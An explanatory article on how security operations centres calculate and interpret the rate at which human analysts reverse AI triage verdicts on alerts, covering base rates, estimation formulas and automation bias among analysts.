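# Analyst override rates as a measure of trust and calibration in AI security alert triage

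## What is an analyst overriding, and how is the rate calculated?

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems and investigates security alerts. Monitoring software raises far more alerts than the team can study in depth, so the work begins with triage, the decision either to close an alert as harmless or to investigate it further. AI systems now do part of this work by gathering evidence about an alert and giving a verdict, usually "true positive" (a real threat) or "false positive" (no threat). A human analyst can accept the verdict or reverse it, which is called an override. The override rate is the share of AI verdicts that analysts reverse. People use the rate to judge how accurate the AI is, how vigilant the analysts are or how much they trust the system, but each interpretation depends on what the analysts reversed and which verdicts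 were counted.

### From a login to a closed ticket

Suppose an accountant always logs in from Leeds, and one night her account logs in from Brazil. The login record goes to the SOC's SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs and alerts from many tools. A rule in the SIEM compares the country with the account's history and raises an alert.

Next the AI investigates the alert. According to Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, the documentation for one such product, the agent waits five minutes by default so that late log entries can arrive. It then searches the logs for related activity, checks internet addresses and files against records of known attacks, and looks up when the organisation first and last saw them. A run takes about a minute on average. The analyst sees a verdict, a confidence level, a short explanation and a timeline of the agent's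 steps. For the accountant's login, the panel might show "false positive, high confidence" because the address belongs to a hotel, the login passed the second authentication check, and the account then opened only its usual files.

The analyst reads this and calls the accountant, who is at home in Leeds, so somebody else is using her account. The analyst changes the verdict to "true positive", writes down why, and opens an investigation. If the analyst had accepted the explanation, the ticket would have closed as a false positive and the intruder would have kept access to the account.

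Either way, the decision leaves a record. In Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, the analyst selects "Change classification" and enters a reason. The agent currently takes feedback only on alerts about suspicious emails. For these alerts, a management page then lists the original classification, the change, who made it and the date.

### The double negative

The terms are confusing because "positive" refers to the alert, which is a positive result from a detection rule. A "false positive" is an alert with no threat behind it, so the AI's "false positive" label means that the rule was wrong. If the label is incorrect, the threat was real and the AI has missed it, which makes the AI's error a false negative.

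To keep the two apart, "benign verdict" will mean the AI's classification of an alert as a false positive or otherwise harmless, and "wrong benign verdict" will mean such a verdict on a real attack. Setting the AI's verdict against the truth gives four outcomes:

| AI's verdict | The alert comes from a real attack | The alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "True positive" (malicious) | Correct: an analyst investigates an attack | Wrong: an analyst spends time on nothing (the AI's false positive) |
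| "False positive" (benign) | Wrong: the SOC misses the attack unless somebody reverses the verdict (the AI's false negative) | Correct: the alert closes and nobody loses time |

The two kinds of error differ greatly in how much harm they do and how easily they are noticed. A wrong malicious verdict wastes part of an hour, and the analyst who investigates it will usually discover the mistake. A wrong benign verdict closes the case, so a missed attack can remain uninvestigated, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Wrong benign verdicts are also much rarer, because most alerts are harmless. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to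 a real attack. Almost every alert an AI triage system handles there belongs in the right-hand column.

Unless stated otherwise, "override" here means the reversal of a benign verdict, which is what the analyst did with the accountant's login.

### Two meanings of "false positive"

The table treats "harmless" as one category, but analysts distinguish between kinds of harmless alert. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) noticed the difference through an odd result in the preliminary survey for *99% False Positives*. Of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, but only six of the same 20 thought intrusion detection systems were inadequate at detecting attacks, while seven disagreed and seven were neutral.

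The researchers asked 21 practitioners in seven SOCs about this. One lead analyst told them, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". The interviewees used "false positive" for two different situations. A false alarm is an alert with no security-related event behind it. A benign trigger is a true alarm that the organisation chooses to ignore because it has a legitimate reason for the activity that matched the rule. One manager gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java, which fires constantly and correctly because many companies knowingly run them. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99% consisted mostly of benign triggers and did not measure how well the technology worked. They based this on the accounts of practitioners, most of them in the United Kingdom, and had no count of alerts, so the distinction is better supported than the proportion.

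The accountant's login could be a false alarm or a benign trigger. If the location database is out of date and she logged in from Leeds, the alert is a false alarm. Expel's *Investigation, Alert, and Incident Selections* (2025), a security provider's guide to its reasons for closing alerts, uses nearly the same case as its example of a false positive, where a login from a Kentucky address was flagged as foreign. If she is on holiday in Brazil, the rule worked as designed and the alert is a benign trigger, which Expel would close as "benign".

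Some cases are hard to classify this way. A manager in Alahmadi and colleagues' study had a customer that sold a product called something like a "drop table". Each sale set off an alert for SQL injection, an attack that smuggles database commands into a web request, because "drop table" is also the command that deletes a table. The researchers present this as a benign condition that tools mistake for an attack, but it is a false positive by Expel's definition because the signature didn't work as intended.

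Vendors label alerts differently. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts* separates the true positive from the "benign true positive", such as a penetration test (an attack that the organisation has ordered on itself), and keeps "false positive" for activity that did not happen. Microsoft's Sentinel, a SIEM, has a closing reason called "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected". Google's agent has two labels. *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (WendyWillner, 2025), the company's announcement of the agent, defines a "true positive" as an alert that warrants further human review and a "false positive" as one without substantial evidence to support such review. The holiday login is therefore a false positive under Google's definition but a benign true positive under Microsoft's.

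How a team labels alerts can change a statistic substantially, even when everyone agrees on the facts. A Google post on labelling practice gives the example of 100 alerts, of which 60 are true positives, 15 are errors and 25 are harmless activity that the rules were meant to detect. The true-positive rate is 60% if the team counts those 25 as false positives and 85% if it counts them as true positives.

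This problem also affects override rates. Suppose the AI can answer only "true positive" or "false positive", while analysts can also choose "benign true positive". An analyst who closes the holiday login under that third label has followed the AI's recommendation, but software that compares labels will record a disagreement. It is safer to compare decisions (close or investigate) and count an override only when they differ. This is why "benign verdict" covers both false alarms and benign triggers.

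### How SOCs deploy AI triage

Whether an analyst can override a verdict depends on where the AI sits in the workflow, which many SOCs have not yet settled. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (SANS Institute, 2026), which drew on 444 responses, found that 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% have integrated them into a defined workflow.

In the most cautious arrangement, the AI acts as an adviser. Google's agent, for example, can investigate an alert and show its findings, leaving the alert open until an analyst deals with it. An analyst's decision then follows every AI verdict, at least in principle.

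A second arrangement uses the AI as a filter. Microsoft's triage agent automatically resolves alerts it classifies as false positives, and leaves the incident open for an analyst when it classifies an alert as a true positive. Microsoft states that in most organisations more than 90% of the emails that users report as suspicious are false positives, and that the agent resolves these automatically. An analyst can reopen one and change its classification, but is not normally required to. Google's *Agentic Automation* describes a more graded filter as an example for customers, in which high-confidence false positives go to an automatic "Close Alert" step and those with low or medium confidence go to an analyst for a second look. An auto-closed alert is one that closes on the AI's classification without human review.

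The AI can also draft the analyst's report. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built such an assistant in a university SOC where students do the first round of triage (*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*). It collects the evidence and writes a report with a verdict, which the analyst checks and can send back with further instructions. In one ticket, the draft called an alert malicious, then changed to "likely false positive" after the analyst told the assistant to examine the network traffic. A system that stores only the last draft would record this as agreement, even though the analyst had prompted the change.

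### Calculating the rate

With these pieces in place the definition is short. The override rate, R, is the number of overrides divided by the number of AI verdicts that analysts reviewed:

R = overrides ÷ verdicts reviewed

In a hypothetical week, a SOC receives 1,000 alerts. The AI labels 800 benign, 100 malicious and 100 uncertain. It automatically closes 600 of the benign alerts and sends the other 200 to analysts, who reverse the verdict on 8. The analysts also review all 100 alerts labeled malicious and decide that 22 were harmless. They then decide whether each of the 100 uncertain alerts is benign or malicious.

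| What the SOC counts | Overrides | Verdicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign verdicts that analysts reviewed | 8 | 200 | 4% |
| All benign verdicts, auto-closed ones included | 8 | 800 | 1% |
| Reviewed benign and malicious verdicts, reversals in both directions | 30 | 300 | 10% |
| The same, plus uncertain verdicts, which never count as overridden | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| The same, but every firm decision on an uncertain verdict counts as an override | 130 | 400 | 32.5% |

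Every line describes the same week and the same decisions. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest.

Including auto-closed alerts in the denominator treats 600 verdicts that no analyst saw as if analysts had accepted them. The rate falls from 4% to 1%, and it would fall further if the SOC closed more alerts automatically, even with no change in the AI or the analysts. Leaving these alerts out is more honest, but the rate then covers only the verdicts that reach an analyst. If the filter closes the high-confidence verdicts, as in Google's example, the 4% describes the 200 verdicts about which the AI was least sure, and the SOC knows nothing about the other 600 unless somebody audits a sample of them. Where a filter closes every benign verdict, as Microsoft's agent does, the reviewed verdicts are only those that an analyst happened to reopen.

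An override rate that counts reversals in both directions combines two different kinds of error. In the invented week, analysts reversed 4% of the benign verdicts they reviewed and 22% of the malicious ones, for a combined rate of 10%. The combined rate would rise in a week with a larger share of malicious verdicts, even if both component rates stayed the same. A manager would want to know which kind of reversal had become more common, because reversing a benign verdict may have saved the SOC from a missed attack, whereas reversing a malicious one saved it some work.

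An "uncertain" verdict is harder to classify because it recommends nothing for the analyst to reverse. Counting any firm decision by the analyst as an override gives the 32.5%, but it penalises a system for returning "uncertain", since the same AI would have a lower rate if it guessed. Leaving uncertain verdicts out of both the numerator and the denominator, and reporting their number separately, avoids this. The problem is harder to see in some products, since a system like Google's can attach low confidence to a "false positive" verdict, and reversing that verdict counts like any other override.

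Mismatched labels can distort the override rate as much as a wrong denominator can. If the analysts accepted 192 benign verdicts but closed 40 of them with the label "benign true positive", software that compares labels would count those 40 as overrides. Added to the 8 real overrides, they would produce a reported rate of 48 out of 200, or 24%, instead of 4%.

Here, R is the number of benign verdicts that analysts overrode divided by the number of benign verdicts they reviewed (the first line of the table), unless a source counts differently.

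### Why teams watch it

The override rate is attractive because a SOC can calculate it as soon as tickets close, with almost no extra work, from data it already stores. Elastic, for example, describes closed cases that hold the AI's verdict, the analyst's reason for closing and a field for whether the AI was right, so a team could count disagreements from those records.

Measuring accuracy directly takes much longer because it requires ground truth, an independent finding of whether each alert was an attack. For a closed alert, that means investigating again or waiting for other signs of an attack. Few SOCs have time for this. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams could not keep pace with their alerts, and adds that in many organisations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. Buyers can't always look up a tool's accuracy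 either. TechInformed, a trade publication, noted that Google had disclosed how many alerts its agent handled and how much time it saved, but not its false-positive rates.

Vendors also use agreement to measure performance. Google evaluates its agent partly by what WendyWillner calls "verdict alignment", which compares the agent's verdict with a human expert's on the same alert, though it also runs the agent on test sets with known answers. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, tells security teams to pull 90 days of override data and to treat a high rate as a sign that the model has drifted or fits its environment poorly. A team that applied this advice to the invented week above could get a rate of 1% or 32.5%, depending on how it calculated the rate, and would have to decide what counts as high.

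## What does the override rate say about the model's accuracy?

The override rate R reflects analysts' mistakes as well as the AI's, because analysts miss some wrong verdicts and reverse some correct ones. If analysts reversed every wrong verdict and left every correct one alone, a 1% override rate on benign verdicts would mean that the AI was right about 99% of them. Since analysts make mistakes, the AI's actual accuracy could be higher or lower.

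### The override equation

A benign verdict is either wrong or correct, and an analyst can override it in either case. Three quantities describe what happens:

- The verdict error rate, e, is the share of benign verdicts that are wrong.
- The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong benign verdicts that analysts override.
- The mistaken override rate, f, is the share of correct benign verdicts that analysts override.

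Wrong verdicts make up a share e of the total, and analysts override a share d of them, which contributes e × d to the override rate. Correct verdicts make up the remaining 1 − e, and analysts override a share f of those, which contributes (1 − e) × f. Adding the two gives

R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The override rate is the share of verdicts that were wrong and that analysts reversed, plus the share that were correct but that analysts reversed anyway.

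Epidemiologists use the same equation for medical tests. A wrong verdict corresponds to a diseased patient and an override to a positive test result, so R corresponds to the share of people who test positive. Lewis and Torgerson (2012) warn in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* that this share may differ greatly from the share who have the disease, and that public health studies still routinely report it.

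### Three SOCs with the same rate

In this invented example, three SOCs each review 10,000 benign verdicts and report an override rate of about 0.95%. Each wrong verdict represents one attack.

| SOC | e | d | f | Wrong verdicts | Caught | Missed | Correct verdicts overridden | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0.95% |
| B | 0.5% | 10% | 0.9% | 50 | 5 | 45 | 90 | 0.95% |
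| C | 5% | 15% | 0.2% | 500 | 75 | 425 | 19 | 0.94% |

A manager who saw only the last column of the table could not tell these three SOCs apart. SOC A has a good model and attentive analysts. SOC B has the same model, but its analysts catch only one in ten of its wrong verdicts, and most of their overrides are on harmless alerts. SOC C has a model that is ten times worse and analysts who rarely disagree with it. As a result, SOC C misses 85 times as many attacks as SOC A.

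Checking which overrides were right would not help rank the models correctly either. About 80% of the overrides in SOC C were right, against 47% in SOC A, because SOC C's model makes so many mistakes that an analyst who overrides it is usually correcting one.

The equation has three unknowns, but the SOC has observed only one number. Lewis and Torgerson describe the same problem for a single imperfect test in a single population, and explain how to get the missing information. If every subject is given three independent tests, there are eight possible patterns of results. Since the total is fixed, that gives seven independent counts, which is enough to estimate seven unknowns (the prevalence and two accuracy figures for each test). A SOC could imitate this by having three analysts judge the same verdicts separately. But the method assumes that the tests do not share mistakes, and three analysts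 who have all read the same persuasive explanation from the AI would probably make the same ones.

If a team knows d and f from some other source, such as wrong verdicts planted in the queue, it can rearrange the equation to find e:

e = (R − f) ÷ (d − f)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it in the same way. The estimator fails when d equals f, meaning that analysts override wrong and correct verdicts equally often. R is then the same however good the model is, so it can't be used to estimate e.

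The formula is also very sensitive to f when errors are rare. For SOC A, an f of 0.5% gives the correct e, 0.5%. If the team believed f was 0.9%, the estimate would fall below 0.06%. Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the test's false-positive rate, because the validation study behind it included only 32 uninfected people.

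### What happens when the model improves

We might reasonably expect R to fall in proportion to the model's errors. In the next table, the analysts' d and f stay at 90% and 0.5% while the model's error rate falls tenfold twice.

| e | Right overrides per 10,000 | Mistaken overrides per 10,000 | R | Share of overrides that are right | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 450 | 48 | 5.0% | 90% | 50 |
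| 0.5% | 45 | 50 | 0.95% | 47% | 5 |
| 0.05% | 4.5 | 50 | 0.54% | 8% | 0.5 |

The model becomes a hundred times more accurate, but R falls only by a factor of about nine. It can't fall much further, because analysts still reverse 0.5% of the correct verdicts and nearly all the verdicts are now correct. A team with a target of 0.3% for R would never reach it by improving the model.

The share of overrides that are right falls from about 90% to 8% because the model gives fewer wrong verdicts for analysts to catch. Analysts still catch the same proportion of wrong verdicts and mistakenly override the same proportion of correct ones. A manager who audited the overrides might well conclude, wrongly, that the analysts had become careless or obstinate.

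R also becomes less sensitive to missed attacks as the model improves. Suppose the analysts stop catching wrong verdicts, so that d falls from 90% to zero while f stays the same. If e is 5%, R drops from 5.0% to 0.5%, which somebody would notice. If e is 0.05%, R drops from 0.54% to 0.50%, which looks like ordinary variation.

The 0.5% used for f may be too low. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, includes a human baseline drawn from operational data. Second-tier analysts, who handle the cases that first-line staff pass on, recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and dismiss 70–80% of false positives, so they treat the other 20–30% of harmless alerts as threats. If analysts reviewing an AI's verdicts did the same, R would be about 25% even with e at 0.5%, and fewer than 2% of the overrides would be right. However, the baseline describes people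 judging alerts, and the AI's verdict and evidence may change how they judge. A SOC with an override rate near 1% must have an f much lower than 20–30%. The AI's evidence may help its analysts recognise harmless alerts, or they may go along with whatever the AI concludes, and R would be low in both cases.

### The base-rate argument

The second table illustrates a general result about searching for rare things, which Axelsson (2000) applied to security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base rate is how common something is before anyone tests for it. People tend to ignore it when they judge what a positive result means, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

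Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. These form 100,000 events of ten records each, and two of the events are intrusions. If a detector catches both and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 100,000, it produces about one false alarm a day, and only 66% of its alarms are genuine. With a detection rate of 70%, which he considered more realistic, the figure falls to 58%. If the detector raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, it produces about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are genuine even if it catches every intrusion. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

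An analyst who reviews benign verdicts is also a detector of the AI's mistakes, with the verdict error rate e as the base rate, d as the detection rate and f as the false alarm rate. When e is small, mistaken overrides outnumber correct ones unless f is even smaller.

Ndichu and colleagues still describe this constraint as a primary driver of alert fatigue, and *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) provides a recent measurement. One detector it tested had an AUROC of 0.879, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of attacks above harmless cases. When 2% of cases were attacks and the alarm threshold was intended to catch 80% of them, the detector still produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

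Axelsson also noticed the reverse case, which matters more for benign verdicts. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, even if the detector is poor. In his example, a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of the records correctly. Similarly, an AI triage system can have a very low e because attacks are rare rather than because it recognises them.

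This makes it important to distinguish e from the miss rate, the share of real attacks that the AI labels benign. In a SOC where 0.01% of alerts come from real attacks, an AI that called every alert benign would have a miss rate of 100% but an e of only 0.01%. Tsegai and colleagues report the miss rate alongside the negative predictive value, the share of dismissed alerts that are benign, which equals 1 − e. They insist on reading such measures together because a system that dismisses everything would leave analysts with no work.

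Laboratory tests can be misleading about e for the same reason. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested language models on 100 alerts, half of them attacks. GPT-5 classified 48 of the 50 attacks and all 50 false positives correctly, so 2 of its 52 benign verdicts were wrong and e was 3.8%. If it missed the same 4% of attacks in a SOC where one alert in 10,000 came from an attack, e would be about four in a million.

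The error rate can also be very high. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a language model on a simulated alert stream in which more than half of the scored alerts came from attacks. The model closed about 90% of the false positives, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it an attack, so roughly a third or more of its closures were wrong. These wrong closures left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the system had detected with no alert in the analysts' queue.

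Even the base rate depends on whether failed attack attempts count as attacks. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a study of alerts in the SOC behind the 0.01% figure. According to the summary of its results in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), the SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, so roughly 2 to 13 a day were true attacks. Another 27% came from attempts that did not lead to a compromise, and 49% were benign triggers. An AI that closed every alert in that SOC would have an e of 0.01% if failed attempts count as harmless and about 27% if they count as attacks. A team has to decide how to count them before it can estimate e.

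### The effect on people who judge alerts

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how a change in the base rate affects human judgement. The study predates current AI triage, and its participants judged alerts without an AI verdict to accept or reverse.

The researchers recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in 2019, mainly through computing mailing lists and security courses. Each played a junior analyst reviewing "impossible travel" alarms, in which one user logs in from two places too far apart for the time between the logins. They saw details such as the number of failed logins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN, which can make a login appear to come from another country. They also had a playbook explaining how to weigh the evidence. For each alarm, they could escalate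 it, not escalate it or answer "I don't know".

The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group saw 25 true and 25 false alarms, a false alarm rate of 50%. The other saw 7 true and 43 false alarms, a rate of 86%. The researchers did not tell participants the false alarm rate or whether their answers were right. They excluded one participant who failed an attention check, which left 51.

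| Median result | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of escalated alarms that were true) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity (share of true alarms escalated) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision was 47 percentage points lower in the second group ("47% lower" in the abstract), and its participants took about 40% longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The second group's mean sensitivity was also lower, at 0.69 against 0.78, but that difference was not statistically significant.

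The second group escalated more false alarms, which Layman and Roden suggest may have been out of caution. One participant in that group described escalating many alarms that did not clearly deserve it, to avoid missing a threat. But the second group also saw many more false alarms. The published averages for sensitivity and overall correctness imply that participants escalated, on average, about 28% of the false alarms in the first group and 23% in the second. If the first group had kept its own hit and error rates but faced the second group's alarms, its precision would have been about 31%. The change in the mix of alarms is therefore enough to explain the drop in precision, without any decline in judgement. The same effect appears in the table of improving models, where the share of right overrides falls while the analysts stay the same.

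That table assumes that d stays at 90% as wrong verdicts become rarer, and newer work gives some reason to doubt this. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analysed 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the kind of task baggage screeners and radiologists do. It cites experiments in which people missed 10% of targets when targets were common and 30–40% when they were rare, with nothing else changed. People miss rare targets more often mainly because they demand more evidence before reporting one, so they usually raise fewer false alarms as well.

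If this carried over to alert triage, both d and f would tend to fall as the model improved. For the most accurate model in the table, with e at 0.05%, a fall in d from 90% to 65% would raise the number of missed attacks per 10,000 verdicts from 0.5 to about 1.8, while R would move from 0.54% to 0.53%.

It is uncertain whether the effect carries over. Caruso and colleagues describe several studies in which it appeared only when participants received feedback on their answers. That fits Layman and Roden's result, since their participants received no feedback and showed no significant loss of sensitivity. But true alarms made up 14% of their second group's list, which is not rare by SOC standards. Layman and Roden point out that an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock found a loss only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

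### What a team can infer

The override rate, R, limits what the model's error rate could be, especially if someone checks the overrides, but R alone is not enough to calculate it.

The firmest inference from the override rate is a lower bound on the model's error rate, which requires no assumption about the analysts. An override is confirmed when a later, independent investigation shows it was right, so the benign verdict it replaced was certainly wrong. If a SOC reviewed 10,000 benign verdicts and confirmed 45 overrides, the AI was wrong at least 45 times, and its error rate on those verdicts, e, was at least 0.45%.

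The gap between the bound and the true error rate depends on the catch rate. If investigators confirmed every correct override in the three invented SOCs, the bounds would be 0.45%, 0.05% and 0.75%, compared with true error rates of 0.5%, 0.5% and 5%. SOC A's bound is nearly exact, but SOC B's is a tenth of the true rate. A small number of confirmed overrides is therefore poor evidence that the AI makes few mistakes. The bound also covers only verdicts that analysts reviewed, so it excludes auto-closed alerts.

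Upper limits on e and f require some knowledge of the analysts. Because e × d cannot exceed R, a team that knows its analysts catch at least half of the wrong verdicts (d ≥ 0.5) can conclude from an R of 0.95% that e is at most 1.9%. If analysts override wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, f cannot exceed R. Assuming a catch rate without measuring it is risky, as SOC C shows with an e of 5%, far above the 1.9% limit.

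Banks have a similar problem when staff change the credit rating that a model proposes. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) also defines the rate as changed ratings divided by all ratings. Because nobody can predict every default, some overrides would be unavoidable even with a well-calibrated model. The paper tries to calculate how many, so that the bank can attribute the excess to miscalibration. An equivalent benchmark would be much harder to build for a SOC, because a bank eventually finds out which borrowers defaulted, while a SOC may never learn that an alert it closed as harmless was a real attack.

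If R changes suddenly by more than chance can explain, and the counting rules are the same, then the model, the alert mix or the analysts must have changed. Suppose R doubles in SOC A, from 0.95% to 1.9%. The model may have become worse, with e rising from 0.5% to about 1.6%, or the analysts may have become more suspicious of harmless alerts, with f rising from 0.5% to about 1.5%. The doubling could not have happened just because analysts caught more of the wrong verdicts, since catching all 50 would raise R only to 1.0%.

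In a small queue, the override rate can vary widely from week to week by chance alone. A SOC that reviews 200 benign verdicts a week and overrides 4% of them on average will average 8 overrides a week, but any count from 3 to 14 would be unremarkable.

The override rate might depend heavily on which analysts are on shift. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) had three analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company judge the same 2,000 alerts without seeing any model's scores. The analysts escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of the alerts, and agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. The study was small, and it probably exaggerates how much careful analysts differ, because sessions of about 45 minutes left little more than a second per alert.

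The mix of alerts can also change. At a second organisation, a government health agency, Ghifiardi and Rachman ran two anomaly-detection models unaltered for three months. The share of alerts that were real threats fell from 80.5% in the first month to 55.5% in the third, and the harmless share of the alerts one model selected rose from 27% to 49%. Neither model ranked the agency's alerts better than chance, so their results were bound to follow the base rate, but someone watching only the output could have wrongly concluded that a model was getting worse.

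The kind of harmless alert matters as well as the number. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, the detector with the AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary benign cases and 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that are hard to tell from attacks. If analysts respond similarly, a software rollout that creates legitimate but suspicious-looking activity could raise f, and therefore R, even though everyone works as before.

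### When nobody finds an error

If a team re-investigates a sample of n benign verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. This figure comes from the rule of three, which approximates the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the true error rate is p, the chance that a random sample of n verdicts contains no errors is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small p, the chance is close to e^(−np), which equals 5% when np is about 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n. The approximation works well for samples larger than about 30.

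If a team re-investigates 300 verdicts and finds no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is therefore 1%, or 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000. To lower that limit to 0.05%, the error rate of the best model in the table above, the team would have to re-investigate 6,000 verdicts and find no errors. GPT-5 made no errors on 50 false positives in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% on alerts of that kind.

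Medical researchers apply this rule to side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, warns that detecting no events does not prove that a treatment is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

If a SOC reinvestigates a random sample of 300 verdicts and finds no errors, that limits e to about 1%, provided that the investigations were good enough to find an attack. Finding no overrides in 300 verdicts that analysts reviewed limits only R. If analysts catch one wrong verdict in ten, as in SOC B, e could still be nearly 10% when R is below 1%.

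Overrides are closely parallel to the drug side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using the rate of such reports to classify how often a side effect occurs. Analysts also choose whether to override, and the absence of an override may mean only that nobody looked closely enough to object.

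## Does a low rate mean that analysts accept wrong verdicts?

A low override rate can mean that analysts accept wrong verdicts, but the rate is also low when they have good reason to accept the AI's verdicts. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) describes an experiment at Microsoft in which both seem to have happened. Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that carried a wrong benign verdict, while analysts who worked without the AI missed 17%. Those who saw the verdicts also raised far fewer false alarms, so whether they were wrong to rely on the AI depends on how much harm a missed attack does.

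### How automation bias arises

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without adequately checking the evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define it as the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It includes omission errors, in which people overlook a problem because the system did not detect it, and commission errors, in which they follow wrong advice. Accepting a wrong benign verdict combines the two, because the AI missed the attack and also recommended closing the alert.

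The bias arises because accepting a verdict takes less effort than checking it. An analyst who doubts a benign verdict has to search the logs, look up addresses and perhaps phone the user. If the last hundred verdicts were right, checking them would have changed nothing. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other diagnostic information or to think hard about what they have.

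Complacency is the related habit of no longer checking a system that usually works. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once, and they are at the end of a shift. It adds that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine advises that a case is normal, the medical equivalent of a benign verdict. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* also names time pressure and task complexity as causes. SOCs have most of these conditions. Malamas and Koutras, in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, describe analysts who process large numbers of alerts under time pressure, with tools that vary in reliability.

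An experiment in medicine gives an idea of how large the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their score still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These percentages do not carry over to practice, because the suggestions were simulated and no hospital would knowingly use a product that was wrong so often.

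Adding a second reviewer may not help. *Check the box!*, which summarises earlier flight-simulator experiments, reports that crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Making people responsible for the accuracy of their decisions reduced the bias. People also performed better when the researchers told them about it and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) applied these ideas to SOCs in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, for which they screened 599 articles and reviewed 48. They warn that greater automation can lead analysts to stop looking for evidence that confirms or contradicts a tool's output. They recommend showing analysts how reliable the tool has been over time and how confident it is in each recommendation. In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), they also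 recommend regularly assessing the automation's performance and providing training in how it works.

Tilbury and Flowerday's review *Humans and Automation* (2024) notes that analysts have reported missing, ignoring and failing to act on critical alerts. It advises SOCs to automate well-defined processes and less severe threats more heavily, and to leave ambiguous processes to people. Analysts may not want collaborative work such as reviewing an AI's verdicts. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) reports that the 720 analysts surveyed preferred work that was either entirely human or fully automated, and showed little interest in collaborative arrangements.

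### Why rare attacks are easy to miss

Most benign verdicts are right partly because attacks are rare, and people tend to miss rare things even without AI. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it underlies the miss rates from Caruso and colleagues in the previous section.

Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners, and others that found drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards became rare.

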